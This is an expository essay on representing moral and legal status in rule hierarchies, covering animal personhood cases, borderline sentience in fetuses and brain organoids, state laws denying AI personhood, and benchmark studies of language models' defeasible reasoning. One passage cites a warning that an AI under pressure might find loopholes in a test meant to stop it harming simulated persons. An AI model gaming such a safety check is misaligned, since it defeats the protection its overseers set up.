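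The first network no longer implies either that Ben has full status or that he lacks it. To exclude him, someone would have to add a rule that only beings who can reason have full status.

A designer can't tell which network the hierarchy contains by testing it on ordinary adults, because both networks give the same results for everyone who can reason. If a hierarchy contains the whole first network plus the direct link, the direct link looks redundant, like the link from exhibited mammals to inspection. Deleting it would not change any result for Ada but would remove Ben's protection.

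The direct link also has to be strict. Suppose it were a default, "humans normally have full status", and someone added "normally, humans who can't reason lack full status". Under specificity, the second rule would override the first because it covers a narrower class, and so would any other conflicting default about exceptional humans.

Rational closure would cause trouble even without the extra rule. Ben is an exceptional human because he can't reason, so he would lose all the defaults about humans, including the one about status. Because of this effect, known as drowning, a program that encoded Cohen's view would give no answer about the status of humans who can't reason, even though Cohen wrote the reply to defend their status.

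Finnis's view has a different structure:

$$\text{Human} \Rightarrow \text{RootCapacity} \Rightarrow \text{FullStatus}$$

Ben's status again comes from a feature, a root capacity for reason, but no human lacks this one, so he isn't an exception. It is difficult to check whether a being has this capacity. If the only evidence that Ben has it is that he is human, the program will give the same answers as it would if it linked being human directly to moral status.

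### Could have been a person

Shelly Kagan's *What's wrong with speciesism?* (2016) proposes a view between these two. He argues that most people accept what he calls modal personism, rather than speciesism, which favours humans just for being human. A person here is a rational and self-conscious being, and a modal person is anyone who is or could have been a person. On this view, modal persons count for more than other beings. Ben could have been a person if his birth had gone differently, but Tommy, if he isn't already a person, could not have been one. Kagan is not confident that the view can be adequately defended, but thinks it deserves consideration.

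Modal personism is about the individual, so it doesn't require choosing which class sets the norm. But it divides humans in a way that few people would accept. Suppose Lena was conceived with a genetic condition that made it impossible for her ever to reason. She and Ben have the same abilities and need the same care. If Lena could not have existed without her condition, she is not a modal person, although Ben is.

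It is also unclear why a missed possibility should matter. A candidate who could have won an election doesn't get the powers of the office. And if scientists invented a treatment that made puppies rational, every untreated puppy could have been a person. A puppy's status would then depend on the state of medicine, even though nothing about the puppy had changed.

The table compares the three accounts on the assumption that Tommy can't reason in the demanding sense they require. Each account serves here only as a sufficient condition for full status.

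| Being | Status from own ability to reason | Status from human kind | Modal personism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, who can reason | Full | Full | Full |
| Ben, injured at birth | No conclusion | Full | Full |
| Lena, who could never have reasoned | No conclusion | Full | No conclusion |
| Tommy | No conclusion | No conclusion | No conclusion |
| Rachels's chimpanzee | Full | No conclusion | Full |

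The three accounts agree about Ada and Tommy, so a designer who wants to know which theory a hierarchy contains should test it on Ben, Lena and Rachels's chimpanzee instead.

### Tommy in court

In 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, asked a New York court for a writ of habeas corpus on behalf of a chimpanzee named Tommy. The writ lets a court free a person from unlawful detention. The group didn't claim that Tommy's owners had broken any animal welfare law, so the case depended on whether he was legally a person.

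An appeals court ruled unanimously that a chimpanzee was not a legal person. Peters (2014), in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, wrote for the court that society grants rights in exchange for responsibilities, and that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. In a footnote, the judge conceded that some humans are less able to bear duties than others, but wrote that human beings "collectively" have a unique ability to bear legal responsibility.

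The word "collectively" makes this different from ordinary inheritance, because a property of a group need not belong to its members. Rats are widespread, for example, but Pip is not. To get from humanity's abilities to Ben's rights, the court needs a further rule that members of a group that can bear duties have rights.

The rule's effect depends on what it takes for a group to count as able to bear duties. If every member must be able to bear them, humans don't qualify, because some can't. If it is enough that some members can, primates qualify, and Tommy is a primate. The rule gives the court's result only if it refers to what members *normally* can do and the relevant group is the species. That is Cohen's view, and it requires the same explanation of why the species is the right group.

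The group tried again for Tommy and for another chimpanzee, Kiko, pointing out that infants and comatose people have rights without being able to accept duties. Webber (2017) replied for a second appeals court, in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, that such people are still "members of the human community". The court also rejected the petitions because they repeated earlier ones.

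New York's highest court refused to hear a further appeal. Fahey (2018), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, agreed with the refusal but criticised the lower court's reasoning. Nobody doubts that a parent can seek a writ of habeas corpus for an infant, so a being can have rights without being a moral agent. In Fahey's view, the lower court's conclusion rested only on the fact that a chimpanzee isn't human.

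### The philosophers' brief and Cupp's defence

Seventeen philosophers submitted a brief in support of the chimpanzees, and Andrews and colleagues later expanded it into a book. They argue that the courts misread the social contract tradition. For Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau, people are already persons with natural rights before they make a contract, and the contract turns them into citizens. A contract therefore can't make someone a person, and a being who can't sign one may still be a person.

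They also report an error in the court's evidence. The 2014 opinion quotes *Black's Law Dictionary*, which cites the jurist John Salmond for the view that a person is a being capable of rights *and* duties. The Nonhuman Rights Project checked the original and found that Salmond had written "or". In the notation of description logic, the two definitions are:

$$\text{Person} \equiv \text{Rights} \sqcap \text{Duties} \qquad\quad \text{Person} \equiv \text{Rights} \sqcup \text{Duties}$$

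The first excludes Ben, and the second includes him if he can have rights. But correcting the word doesn't make Tommy a person, because the court was being asked whether he can have rights.

A newer theory removes the need to choose between these definitions by treating legal personhood as a bundle of separate elements. It comes from the legal philosopher Visa Kurki, and Prall (2025) draws on it in *Animal Rights Before Legal Personhood*. Under this theory, infants are passive legal persons, who have basic rights and legal standing but no duties. A designer following it would attach rights and duties to a class by separate links, so that a being can inherit one without the other.

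Cupp, whose earlier work the 2014 court followed, replies to the philosophers that the connection between rights and duties holds for human society as a whole and need not hold for each person. He argues that humans are the only beings we know of for whom moral agency is the norm, and that not even the cleverest chimpanzee meets that norm. On his view, humans with severe impairments belong to the community because they are human.

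Andrews and colleagues call Cupp's position circular because it assumes that humanity is the basis of personhood, which is the point in dispute. They add that how courts have justified rights in the past doesn't show what really justifies them. The appeal to a norm gives Cupp a reason beyond history, but it doesn't explain why Ben's status should depend on a norm he fails to meet, which was Rachels's objection.

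Cupp also appeals to the bonds between humans, noting that people with severe impairments are other people's parents, siblings and children. Andrews and colleagues distinguish two versions of this idea. In the first, fully capable persons extend their status to others they care about. This makes Ben's status depend on other people's affection, which the history of eugenics shows can be unreliable. In the second, which is closer to Kittay's view, everyone becomes a person through relationships, Ada as much as Ben. Either version could include a chimpanzee who lives among people who care about him.

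Cupp worries, more practically, that society may gradually value the least intelligent humans less if judges start to tie personhood to intelligence. Steven Wise, the Nonhuman Rights Project's president, had answered a similar warning by saying that autonomy is sufficient for rights but not necessary. Cupp asks what, if not autonomy, gives rights to a permanently comatose infant. If the answer is a dignity that requires no mental capacity, it is unclear why only humans and clever animals should have it.

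This is a fair challenge to Wise's theory, but the danger Cupp describes is a reason to keep strict protection for all humans, whatever justifies that protection. It doesn't show that Ben has his status because he is human.

### Happy the elephant

In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022), New York's highest court directly considered this question and ruled five to two against Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. DiFiore wrote for the majority that the writ of habeas corpus protects the liberty of humans "because they are humans", and that animals can bear duties "neither individually nor collectively". She also warned that a test of intelligence would have no clear stopping point, since dogs, pigs and chickens might come next, and that nobody could apply such a test to humans. In dissent, Judge Wilson argued that it doesn't matter whether Happy is a "person". Courts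 had used the writ for enslaved people when the law regarded them as property, so he thought courts should ask whether an elephant's confinement could be unjust enough to justify using the writ.

Happy's supporters also relied on her kind. Their experts described the memory, self-awareness and empathy of elephants in general and did not comment on Happy's own circumstances. This is an ordinary default, in which an individual is assumed to have the typical features of its kind. Andrews and colleagues accept using species this way to predict an individual's capacities. But if tests showed that Happy had a brain injury and lacked these abilities, the default would no longer apply to her. Her supporters would then have to give up the claim or argue, as Cohen does for humans, that she keeps the status of her kind.

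### What a hierarchy can leave open

Much of the legal argument treats the protection of humans like Ben and the exclusion of animals like Tommy as a single position. Written as rules, they are separate:

1. $\text{Human}(x) \rightarrow \text{FullStatus}(x)$
2. $\text{Autonomous}(x) \rightarrow \text{FullStatus}(x)$
3. $\text{FullStatus}(x) \rightarrow \text{Human}(x)$

Rule 1 protects Ben. Rule 2, Wise's proposal, would protect Tommy if he is autonomous. The two can't contradict each other, because both only add protections. Rule 3 excludes every animal, and it doesn't follow from rule 1. *Against “Humanism”* calls the combination of rules 1 and 3 "necessary humanism" when it is meant as a claim about which beings could possibly be moral persons. Saying that humans have rights because they are human supports only rule 1.

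A program can therefore show that logic doesn't require a choice between Ben and Tommy. It can find the beings on whom two theories disagree, and check whether Ben's protection depends on a feature he lacks. It can't determine whether rule 1 is true because of a norm, a root capacity or a relationship, or whether rule 3 is true at all. Those are moral questions, and adding facts about chimpanzees or brain injuries to the hierarchy won't answer them without a premise about which facts matter.

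A designer can still act before philosophers agree. The designer can add Rule 1 as a strict link, since nearly everyone in the dispute wants to protect Ben, and record the competing reasons beside it. Rule 3 should stay out unless someone with the authority to exclude animals has decided to do so. Without Rule 3, the program cannot prove that Tommy lacks full status, and questions about him go to a person.

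## How should a hierarchy treat borderline entities?

Everyone agrees that Ben is human and Pip is a mammal, and so that the rules for humans and mammals cover them, but people disagree about what follows from those facts. With a rule that protects *sentient beings*, even whether the rule applies can be unclear, because it is indeterminate whether a borderline entity belongs to the class.

### Why defaults don't help

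A program can apply a default only once it has derived the default's premise. The default "Sentient beings are normally protected from cruelty" does not apply to a fetus while its capacity to feel is gradually emerging, because the program can derive neither that the fetus is sentient nor that it isn't.

A designer could add the default "mammal fetuses are normally sentient" so that the program has an answer. But this treats the fetus like an animal with a missing record, when there may be no further information that could settle a truly borderline case.

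The difficulty is clearest in a sorites argument. In the standard example, which Mahtani (2018) gives in *Vagueness*, a million grains make a heap and "heap" has no sharp boundary, so it seems to follow that one grain makes a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, such an argument needs a finite series, ordered along the dimension that decides whether the word applies.

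Embryonic development provides one. Pip took about 21 days, or 504 hours, to develop from a fertilised egg into a newborn rat. Suppose that she could feel pain at birth, and let $S(n)$ mean "Pip was sentient $n$ hours after fertilisation":

$$S(504), \qquad S(n) \rightarrow S(n-1) \text{ for every } n \text{ from 1 to 504}, \qquad \text{so } S(0)$$

Each step is plausible because an hour's growth seems too little to turn a being that can't feel into one that can. Yet together the steps imply that a fertilised egg is sentient. A human version, the Continuity Argument, traces moral status back to fertilisation. Prijić-Samaržija, in *Bioethical Issues and Sorites Paradox*, describes it as one of the most influential arguments against embryo research and abortion. But the steps work equally well in reverse. If the egg isn't sentient and an hour never makes the difference, newborn rats aren't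 sentient either.

The argument still fails if its steps are weakened to defaults. Suppose the program has 504 defaults of the form "if Pip was sentient at hour $n$, she was normally sentient at hour $n-1$", plus the strict fact that the egg was not sentient at fertilisation. In Reiter's logic, the program works back from birth until the next step would contradict that fact, and so concludes that Pip was sentient one hour after fertilisation.

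If the designer adds matching defaults that run forward from the egg, there are 504 extensions, each with the boundary at a different hour. A skeptical reasoner then accepts only the two end points and leaves the 503 hours between them open. This is reasonable for the middle of the pregnancy, but it leaves the first hour just as open.

Supervaluationism, a leading theory of vagueness, has a similar structure. On this theory, a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the line. "There was a first hour at which Pip was sentient" is then true, although no particular hour is the right one. On another theory, the epistemic theory, there is a sharp boundary but nobody can know where it is, so every borderline case is a case of ignorance. Collins rejects both theories in *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders*. He objects to supervaluationism because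 it is also vague which lines are acceptable, a problem called higher-order vagueness.

### A brain organoid

A human brain organoid is a small three-dimensional structure that researchers grow from human stem cells to study brain development and disease. *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* (Ishida, Kagan et al., 2026) reports that current organoids mature no further than parts of an early prenatal brain and very probably lack the complexity that sentience requires. It also notes that organoids don't fit neatly into any of the legal categories of human subjects, animals, human tissue and inanimate research materials.

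A more advanced organoid would be a harder case. Suppose a laboratory grows one, organoid 12, that has some but not all of the features scientists associate with sentience. The hierarchy has the rule "sentient beings are protected", which here means that a committee must review any experiment on them. A designer could record organoid 12's membership in the class *sentient being* in four ways.

### A stipulated threshold

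The simplest approach is to set a threshold. *Modeling neurodegenerative diseases with brain organoids* suggests that an organoid comparable to a 20-week fetus could have subjective experiences. If the designer sets the threshold there and organoid 12 is comparable to a 19-week fetus, it gets no protection until it matures by another week, and then it gets full protection.

The law often works this way. The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010), which governs experiments on animals, covers mammal fetuses from the last third of their normal development, as the UK's 1986 Act does. For Pip, that was from hour 336, the end of her fourteenth day. The directive's preamble bases this rule on scientific evidence that these fetuses are at an increased risk of experiencing pain. The rule only needs a date that inspectors can check and that roughly matches the evidence, so sentience doesn't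 have to begin at hour 336.

The Directive also covers experiments on earlier fetuses, such as a ten-day-old rat fetus, if the laboratory will let the animal live into the last third of gestation and the experiment is likely to make it suffer then. A program therefore needs to record what staff intend to do with the fetus as well as its age.

A threshold of this kind doesn't apply to organoid 12. The Directive covers non-human vertebrates and cephalopods, and an organoid has no normal development, so it has no last third. A designer would need another scale. *Brain Organoids* mentions one candidate, the perturbational complexity index, which measures how far a network integrates information. Researchers developed it to assess consciousness in patients.

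The main objection is that any line is arbitrary. An organoid just above the line is almost identical to one just below it, but only one of them gets a review. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* rejects the reply that the line is merely vague. It defends the view that crossing a threshold makes only a moderate difference, while large differences in status depend on how far beings are from it. On that view, an all-or-nothing rule may still be a convenient policy, but it exaggerates the moral difference between an organoid at 19 weeks and one at 20.

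### Degrees of membership

Fuzzy description logic replaces yes-or-no membership with a degree from 0 to 1. *Reasoning within Fuzzy Description Logics* (Straccia, 2011) computes "and" as the minimum of two degrees, "or" as the maximum, and "not" as 1 minus the degree. *Fuzzy Ontology Representation using OWL 2* (Bobillo and Straccia, 2010) gives the usual condition for inclusion, that one fuzzy class is included in another when nothing belongs to the first to a higher degree than to the second.

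If organoid 12 is sentient to degree 0.3, the rule about sentient beings gives:

$$0.3 = \text{Sentient}(o) \leq \text{Protected}(o)$$

So it is protected to at least degree 0.3.

Degrees offer an attractive answer to the sorites argument. Suppose that Pip's degree of sentience rose evenly from 0 at fertilisation to 1 at birth. In Łukasiewicz logic, a standard fuzzy logic, "if $A$ then $B$" has degree $\min(1 - a + b,\, 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the degrees of $A$ and $B$. Each step of the argument then has degree $1 - \frac{1}{504}$, or about 0.998, which explains why it looks safe. But each step lowers the degree of the conclusion by $\frac{1}{504}$, so after 504 steps it reaches 0. Collins also thinks fuzzy logic may resolve the paradox.

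The result depends on which fuzzy logic the designer picks, however. Bobillo and Straccia describe a second way of measuring inclusion, which uses an implication function. In the version named after Lotfi Zadeh, who introduced fuzzy sets, "if $A$ then $B$" has degree $\max(1 - a,\, b)$. If the rule about sentient beings must hold to degree 1, then

$$\max(1 - 0.3,\ \text{Protected}(o)) = 1$$

and organoid 12 must be protected to degree 1. The same record gives 0.3 under one definition and full protection under the other, and no experiment on the organoid could show which definition is right.

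Protection to degree 0.3 also has no clear meaning, because the committee either reviews an experiment or doesn't. The number could serve as a weight, so that organoid 12's suffering counts for 0.3 of a rat's. *When to create embryos or organoids for research* similarly suggests that an entity may have partial moral status in proportion to its capacities. But this is a moral claim that fuzzy logic can't establish. A being could be clearly sentient and still have low status, or be a borderline case of sentience whose pain, if it counts as pain, matters as much as anyone's.

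Storing degrees as annotations also carries a practical risk. Bobillo and Straccia do this so that people can use existing OWL software, but ordinary reasoners ignore annotations. If the 0.3 is an annotation on the entry "organoid 12 is sentient", an ordinary reasoner will treat the entry as fully true and give the organoid full protection.

### Probability of membership

A probability of 0.3 differs from a degree of 0.3. It implies that organoid 12 either is sentient or isn't, and that we are 30% confident that it is. The statement "organoid 12 is sentient and not sentient" therefore has a probability of 0, but its fuzzy degree is $\min(0.3, 0.7) = 0.3$. Straccia calls imprecise knowledge and uncertain knowledge "orthogonal", meaning that a statement can have either feature without the other.

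A probability makes it easier to decide what to do. Under the expected-cost formula used earlier for the nerve-cell culture, a probability of 0.3 means that the committee should review experiments on organoid 12 if the burden of a needless review is less than about 43% of the harm that a necessary one would prevent. A review is usually a small burden compared with serious suffering, so organoid 12 would normally get one.

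The weakness of this approach is that the probability depends on how much one trusts each theory of consciousness. Ishida and colleagues note that two leading theories, integrated information theory and the global neuronal workspace theory, have completely different implications for organoids. Suppose one theory makes it 60% likely that organoid 12 is sentient and the other rules it out. Someone who trusts them equally will set the probability at 0.3, but someone who gives the first theory a 10% chance of being correct will set it at 0.06. If "sentient" has no sharp boundary, there may also be no fact about the organoid's sentience for the probability to describe.

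### A third value

The designer could instead record organoid 12's sentience as "undetermined". A simple version uses Straccia's operators with only three values: 0 for false, 1 for true and ½ for undetermined. If organoid 12 has the value ½ for *sentient being*, it has at least ½ for *protected*, so its protection is undetermined unless another rule settles it.

"Undetermined" differs from the "neither" of the open-world assumption, which means only that the program has no proof either way. "Undetermined" can record that somebody has examined the entity and found that it is neither clearly in the class nor clearly outside it. The program can then keep requesting the corridor rat's missing record, but apply the designer's rule for undetermined cases to organoid 12.

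The main objection is that a third value replaces one sharp boundary with two. Somewhere in Pip's 504 hours, her classification must change from "not sentient" to "undetermined", and later from "undetermined" to "sentient", but there is no obvious hour for either change.

| Record for organoid 12 | Resulting protection | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Below a threshold of 20 weeks | None | Near-identical organoids get opposite treatment |
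| Sentient to degree 0.3 | At least 0.3, or 1 with a different implication | A review either happens or doesn't |
| 30% likely to be sentient | Review if its cost is below 43% of the harm | The probability depends on disputed theories |
| Undetermined | Undetermined | Two sharp boundaries, and no instruction for staff |

I think recording borderline entities as "undetermined" is most honest, because it doesn't require a precise number that nobody can defend. But it is only useful with a rule for what staff should do in the meantime.

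### Tests that may err in only one direction

In his December 2008 essay *Nonperson Predicates*, Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for such a rule to solve a different problem. An AI that tries to predict people accurately might build models so detailed that they are people themselves. If it discarded the models that predicted badly, it could accidentally kill trillions of people.

Yudkowsky's proposal was a nonperson predicate, a test that returns 1 for every person and may return either 0 or 1 for anything else:

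$$N(x) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x \text{ is not a person}$$

A result of 1 doesn't establish whether an entity is a person. The test may wrongly flag a rock or a weather model, but it must never classify a person as a nonperson. This makes it easier to design for a vague class, because the test can flag every borderline case along with every person, without locating the exact boundary of personhood.

*Nonperson predicate* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a test with two outputs, "Don't know" and "Definitely not a person". Yudkowsky requires that the test never label a person "Definitely not a person", yet still clear enough programs for a capable AI to run on. A test that cleared only rocks would avoid that mistake but be useless. In 2008 Yudkowsky had no nontrivial example of such a test.

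Overall accuracy is the wrong way to judge such a test, because clearing a sentient being matters more than flagging an insentient one. If exactly one of 1,000 organoids is sentient, a test that clears them all is 99.9% accurate but misses the sentient one. A test that clears 600 insentient organoids and flags the other 400, including the sentient one, is only 60.1% accurate. It clears no sentient organoids, but leads to 399 unnecessary reviews.

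A program's default for unclassified beings affects which mistakes it makes. If it treats everything missing from its list as unprotected, any sentient being that nobody thought to list goes unprotected. If unclassified entities normally need a review, with an exception only for those the program can prove are not sentient, its mistakes are mostly needless reviews. Similarly, the law of war requires soldiers to treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian.

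This protection depends on the proofs being correct. Yudkowsky allows several tests at once and clears an entity if any of them returns 0, which is safe if every test is perfect. But if each of ten independent tests has a 1% chance of wrongly clearing a sentient organoid, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 10%. The 2015 entry also warns that an AI under pressure to model humans accurately might find loopholes in any test. Researchers could feel a similar pressure if clearing an organoid meant less paperwork.

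### Precaution and its price

Precautionary proposals start from evidence that an entity might be sentient. Requiring proof that it isn't would force a laboratory to review every experiment on living brain tissue, because nobody can yet prove that any such tissue isn't sentient. In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls a being a sentience candidate if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility. Jeff Sebo's *The Moral Circle* sets a lower threshold, arguing that any being with a non-negligible chance of mattering morally should get at least some moral weight.

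Ishida and colleagues draw on both. They suggest reviewing research on sentience candidates much as committees already review research on sentient animals, but exempting the many brain organoids that show no plausible sign of sentience. This exemption requires only a lack of evidence for sentience, whereas a nonperson predicate would require proof that the organoid can't feel.

In the hierarchy, *sentience candidate* becomes a class with its own rule:

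$$\text{SentienceCandidate} \Rightarrow \text{ReviewRequired}$$

Organoid 12 falls in this class, so its experiments get a review even though its sentience is undetermined. The new class is also vague, since signs of sentience can be more or less plausible. A designer can't remove the vagueness but can move it to where mistakes do less harm. A mistake at the new class's boundary usually leads to either an unnecessary meeting or a missed review for an organoid with very weak signs of sentience.

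Research that goes to review can still be allowed. Ishida and colleagues, following Birch, want the response to be proportionate, so the closer an organoid comes to sentience, the stronger the case for the research has to be. The committee would ask how important the aim is, whether organoids are a suitable way to achieve it, whether a better option exists, and whether the methods are excessive for the purpose.

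A complete ban on organoid research could do more harm than it prevents, because researchers might use animals instead. Suppose an experiment needs either 100 organoids, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sentient, or 100 rats, which are certainly sentient. If the pain would be equally bad for any sentient subject, the expected suffering is 1,000 times greater with the rats. Ishida and colleagues also argue that it would be inconsistent to forbid research on organoids merely because they are sentient while allowing it on mice. This shows that the two need similar treatment, but a critic of animal research could achieve that by restricting both.

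Others think even the candidate class is likely to include too much. *Integrating neural organoids and AI* argues against overextending protection to entities with hypothetical properties, and compares organoids with brain tissue surgically removed from patients. Such tissue can be larger and more mature than an organoid and may have formed memories, yet people generally think it has no moral status. A designer should therefore test any definition of *sentience candidate* on removed tissue. If the definition includes the tissue, either the definition is too broad or people have been too confident that the tissue has no moral status.

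Over-inclusion could do more harm with AI systems, which can act and own things if the law lets them. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that AI personhood would be unjustified and disastrous. They don't rule out artificial consciousness, but they consider it unlikely in current neural networks and think it would be the wrong kind for personhood. Their argument is a good reason to keep protection from suffering separate from legal personhood, so that a finding that a system can suffer doesn't automatically make it a legal person.

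### Excluding a whole class by law

Several US states have settled AI personhood by rule. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Idaho enacted such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. At the end of June 2026, the article listed as pending bills in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri, and a court challenge to Utah's law by the Nonhuman Rights Project.

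Accounts of the Tennessee bill's status differ. *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (AI Law Wiki, 2026) reports that both chambers had passed it, while *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (AI Law Wiki, 2026) lists it among the bills the governor signed. In September, Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel announced a further bill. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that it would also prevent people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability.

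These laws avoid borderline cases by excluding the entire class. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, the states that have enacted them have also declared embryos to be people. These states therefore treat humans as people from the embryo stage onward, but deny that status to every member of the excluded class, however far it develops.

The laws and bills exclude AI in two ways. The Utah Legislature's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, would also declare AI systems nonsentient. As strict links, the two exclusions are:

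$$\text{AI} \Rightarrow \neg\text{LegalPerson} \qquad\qquad \text{AI} \Rightarrow \neg\text{Sentient}$$

Suppose scientists later agree that one AI system, Iris, is sentient, and somebody enters the finding into the program. The finding doesn't contradict Utah's rule, because Iris can be sentient and still not be a legal person. A separate rule can protect Iris from cruelty, as one already protects Pip, though a court might still have to decide whether that protection is one of the "legal rights" that Utah includes in personhood. If another strict rule made all sentient beings legal persons, the program would derive both that Iris is a legal person and that Iris is not. A judge could resolve the contradiction with the "notwithstanding" clause, but a program would need an explicit priority between the two rules.

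Under Ohio's rule the finding itself is a contradiction:

$$\text{AI}(i),\quad \text{AI} \Rightarrow \neg\text{Sentient},\quad \text{Sentient}(i) \;\vdash\; \bot$$

As with Pip's contradictory record, an OWL reasoner would stop answering questions. A programmer could get it working again by deleting the finding or by no longer classing Iris as AI, but either change would falsify the record. A better solution is to use two names, *legally sentient*, which would follow the statute, and *sentient*, which would follow the evidence. The program could then report that Iris is sentient but that Ohio law treats her as if she weren't.

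An exclusion can also reach entities its drafters probably didn't have in mind. Ohio's definition of AI begins with any "software, machine, or system" that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, including learning. Ishida and colleagues describe a hybrid of cultured human nerve cells and machines that already appears to show goal-directed activity. If a court counted such a hybrid as AI, its nerve cells would be legally nonsentient regardless of the scientific evidence.

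A default such as "AI systems are normally not legal persons" allows exceptions, but legislators may not want courts or companies to add them. The Regulatory Review suggests that a strict exclusion could instead lapse after ten years unless legislators renew it, or that a scientific report of a major change could trigger a mandatory review. Under either proposal, the exclusion would remain strict in the meantime, so no court could make an exception for Iris. None of the laws and bills the article covers includes either provision.

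Many sponsors worry mainly that companies will blame their software for harm. A strict rule that the company remains liable would address that worry directly and be consistent with any later finding about whether the software can feel.

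## How reliably do language models apply defaults and exceptions?

So far, a formal reasoner has applied the hierarchy, and its answers follow from the rules and the chosen method. A laboratory could instead give a language model the rules in plain English and ask whether Pip must be inspected. This is easier to set up because nobody has to translate the rules into OWL, but the model can misapply correct rules. If it gets 99% of cases right, it is still wrong about 100 of the laboratory's ten thousand mammals, and nobody can tell which ones by reading the rules.

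### One new fact at a time

In *DERELAB* (2026), Sadhu, Shahad and Marino tested whether nine language models withdraw a conclusion when they learn of an exception. They generated 900 conversations containing 18,390 questions. Each conversation begins with rules, facts and a question, such as whether a Kitylu is made of titanium. The model then receives one new fact at a time and answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" after each. Words like "Kitylu" are invented, so a model can't rely on memorised facts. A program computes the correct answers by following paths, much as an inheritance network does.

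A third of the conversations use chains of defaults, such as "red objects are generally cubic". The others use class hierarchies, which are either single chains or branching trees. For the chains of defaults, the model must also classify each new fact as strengthening, weakening or not affecting support for the conclusion.

Most of the models handled supporting facts much better than defeating ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of them, counting only cases in which the model's previous answer was "yes":

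| Model | Default chains, supporting fact | Default chains, defeating fact | Inheritance, supporting fact | Inheritance, defeating fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0 | 3.5 | 95.8 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1 | 20.3 | 100 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 30.7 | 91.8 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.3 | 90.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4 | 90.7 | 93.5 | 68.6 |

Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Its effect would depend on how staff phrase the question. If they ask whether Pip must be inspected, and the model still answers "yes" after being told that she was bred for research, she is inspected unnecessarily. If they ask whether they may discard a nerve-cell culture, and the model still answers "yes" after being told that the culture is sentient, the culture loses a protection.

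Inheritance questions were easier overall than questions about default chains. GPT-5.1 answered 55% of the harder yes-or-no questions about default chains correctly, but at least 70% in every set of inheritance questions. But when the new fact was a defeating one, three of the four Gemma models, including the one in the table, did worse in hierarchies than in default chains.

A model also has to ignore facts about other branches of the hierarchy. For example, a new rule about research-bred mice should not change an answer about Pip. In the easier trees, GPT-5.1 changed its answer after 0.9% of these irrelevant facts, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so after 36.2%.

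### Room to think

The instructions allowed the models to output only the answer word. GPT-5.1 ran without extended reasoning, so its 3.5% result measures how it performs without first working through the problem. The best evidence that extended reasoning matters comes from Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without it. Turning it on reduced the gap between the model's scores on supporting and defeating facts in default chains from 67 percentage points to less than one.

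Reasoning before answering isn't always enough. GPT-5-mini also does this but scored only 20.3%, even though it labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion. It seems to have recognised their effect without giving the right new answer.

GPT-5-mini's other results complicate that reading. Where the correct answer changed over a series of updates, it ended with its original answer only 2% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-5.1. Many of GPT-5-mini's mistakes were therefore probably answers of "unknown" or changes that came too late. In a laboratory, "unknown" would be a fairly safe mistake if the software passed such cases to a person.

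The labels may also overstate what the models understood. Sadhu and colleagues normally asked for the answer first and the label second. They reversed the order for six models, but not for GPT-5-mini. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy in labelling defeating facts then fell from 97.0% to 26.4%, so its earlier labels may have depended on the answer it had just given. With the order reversed, the bias was about as large or larger in all six models.

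### Recognising what is irrelevant

In *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING*, Allaway and McKeown (2025) used about 95,000 questions to test whether models recognise how new information affects a conclusion about an inherited property. In one example, cats sleep in trees and a Wumox is a cat, so Wumoxes presumably sleep in trees. The model then receives another fact and has to indicate whether it makes the conclusion more likely, less likely or neither.

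The best of the 12 models scored about 0.64 overall on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that here gives the three possible answers equal weight. Most models did worse with weakening facts than with strengthening ones. But they did better on the questions most like Pip's case, in which the Wumox is a cheetah and the new fact is that cheetahs don't sleep in trees. Seven of the 12 models got more than 95% of these right.

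Some of those models may have been right for a poor reason. Llama 3 was almost perfect on the cheetah questions but almost never right when the new fact was that dogs don't sleep in trees, which has no bearing on Wumoxes because dogs aren't cats. Allaway and McKeown found that most models answered "less likely" more often when the new information contained the word "not". A model with this habit would handle Pip's exemption correctly, but might also wrongly exempt a wild-caught rat from inspections after reading that research-bred mice are not inspected.

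GPT-4 had the opposite tendency. On the smaller set of questions it received, it correctly answered "no impact" for every irrelevant fact about another kind of animal, but it gave that answer so often that it got only 1% of the simplest supporting facts right. A good score on one type of question is therefore weak evidence of reliability unless the test also includes questions that a model with the same tendency would get wrong.

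Part of the shortfall may come from the answer key. When people answered a sample of 390 questions, they agreed with the key 79% of the time. They disagreed with it most about weakening facts and support from other kinds of animal. For example, people may not regard "moose that have lost their teeth" as evidence about whether moose have teeth.

### Conflicts and separate properties

The tests in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) include the two patterns that cause the most trouble in a hierarchy of protections, the Nixon diamond and drowning. In the drowning test, the model is told that dogs are hairy and have four legs, and that Fido is a three-legged dog. It should still conclude that Fido is hairy.

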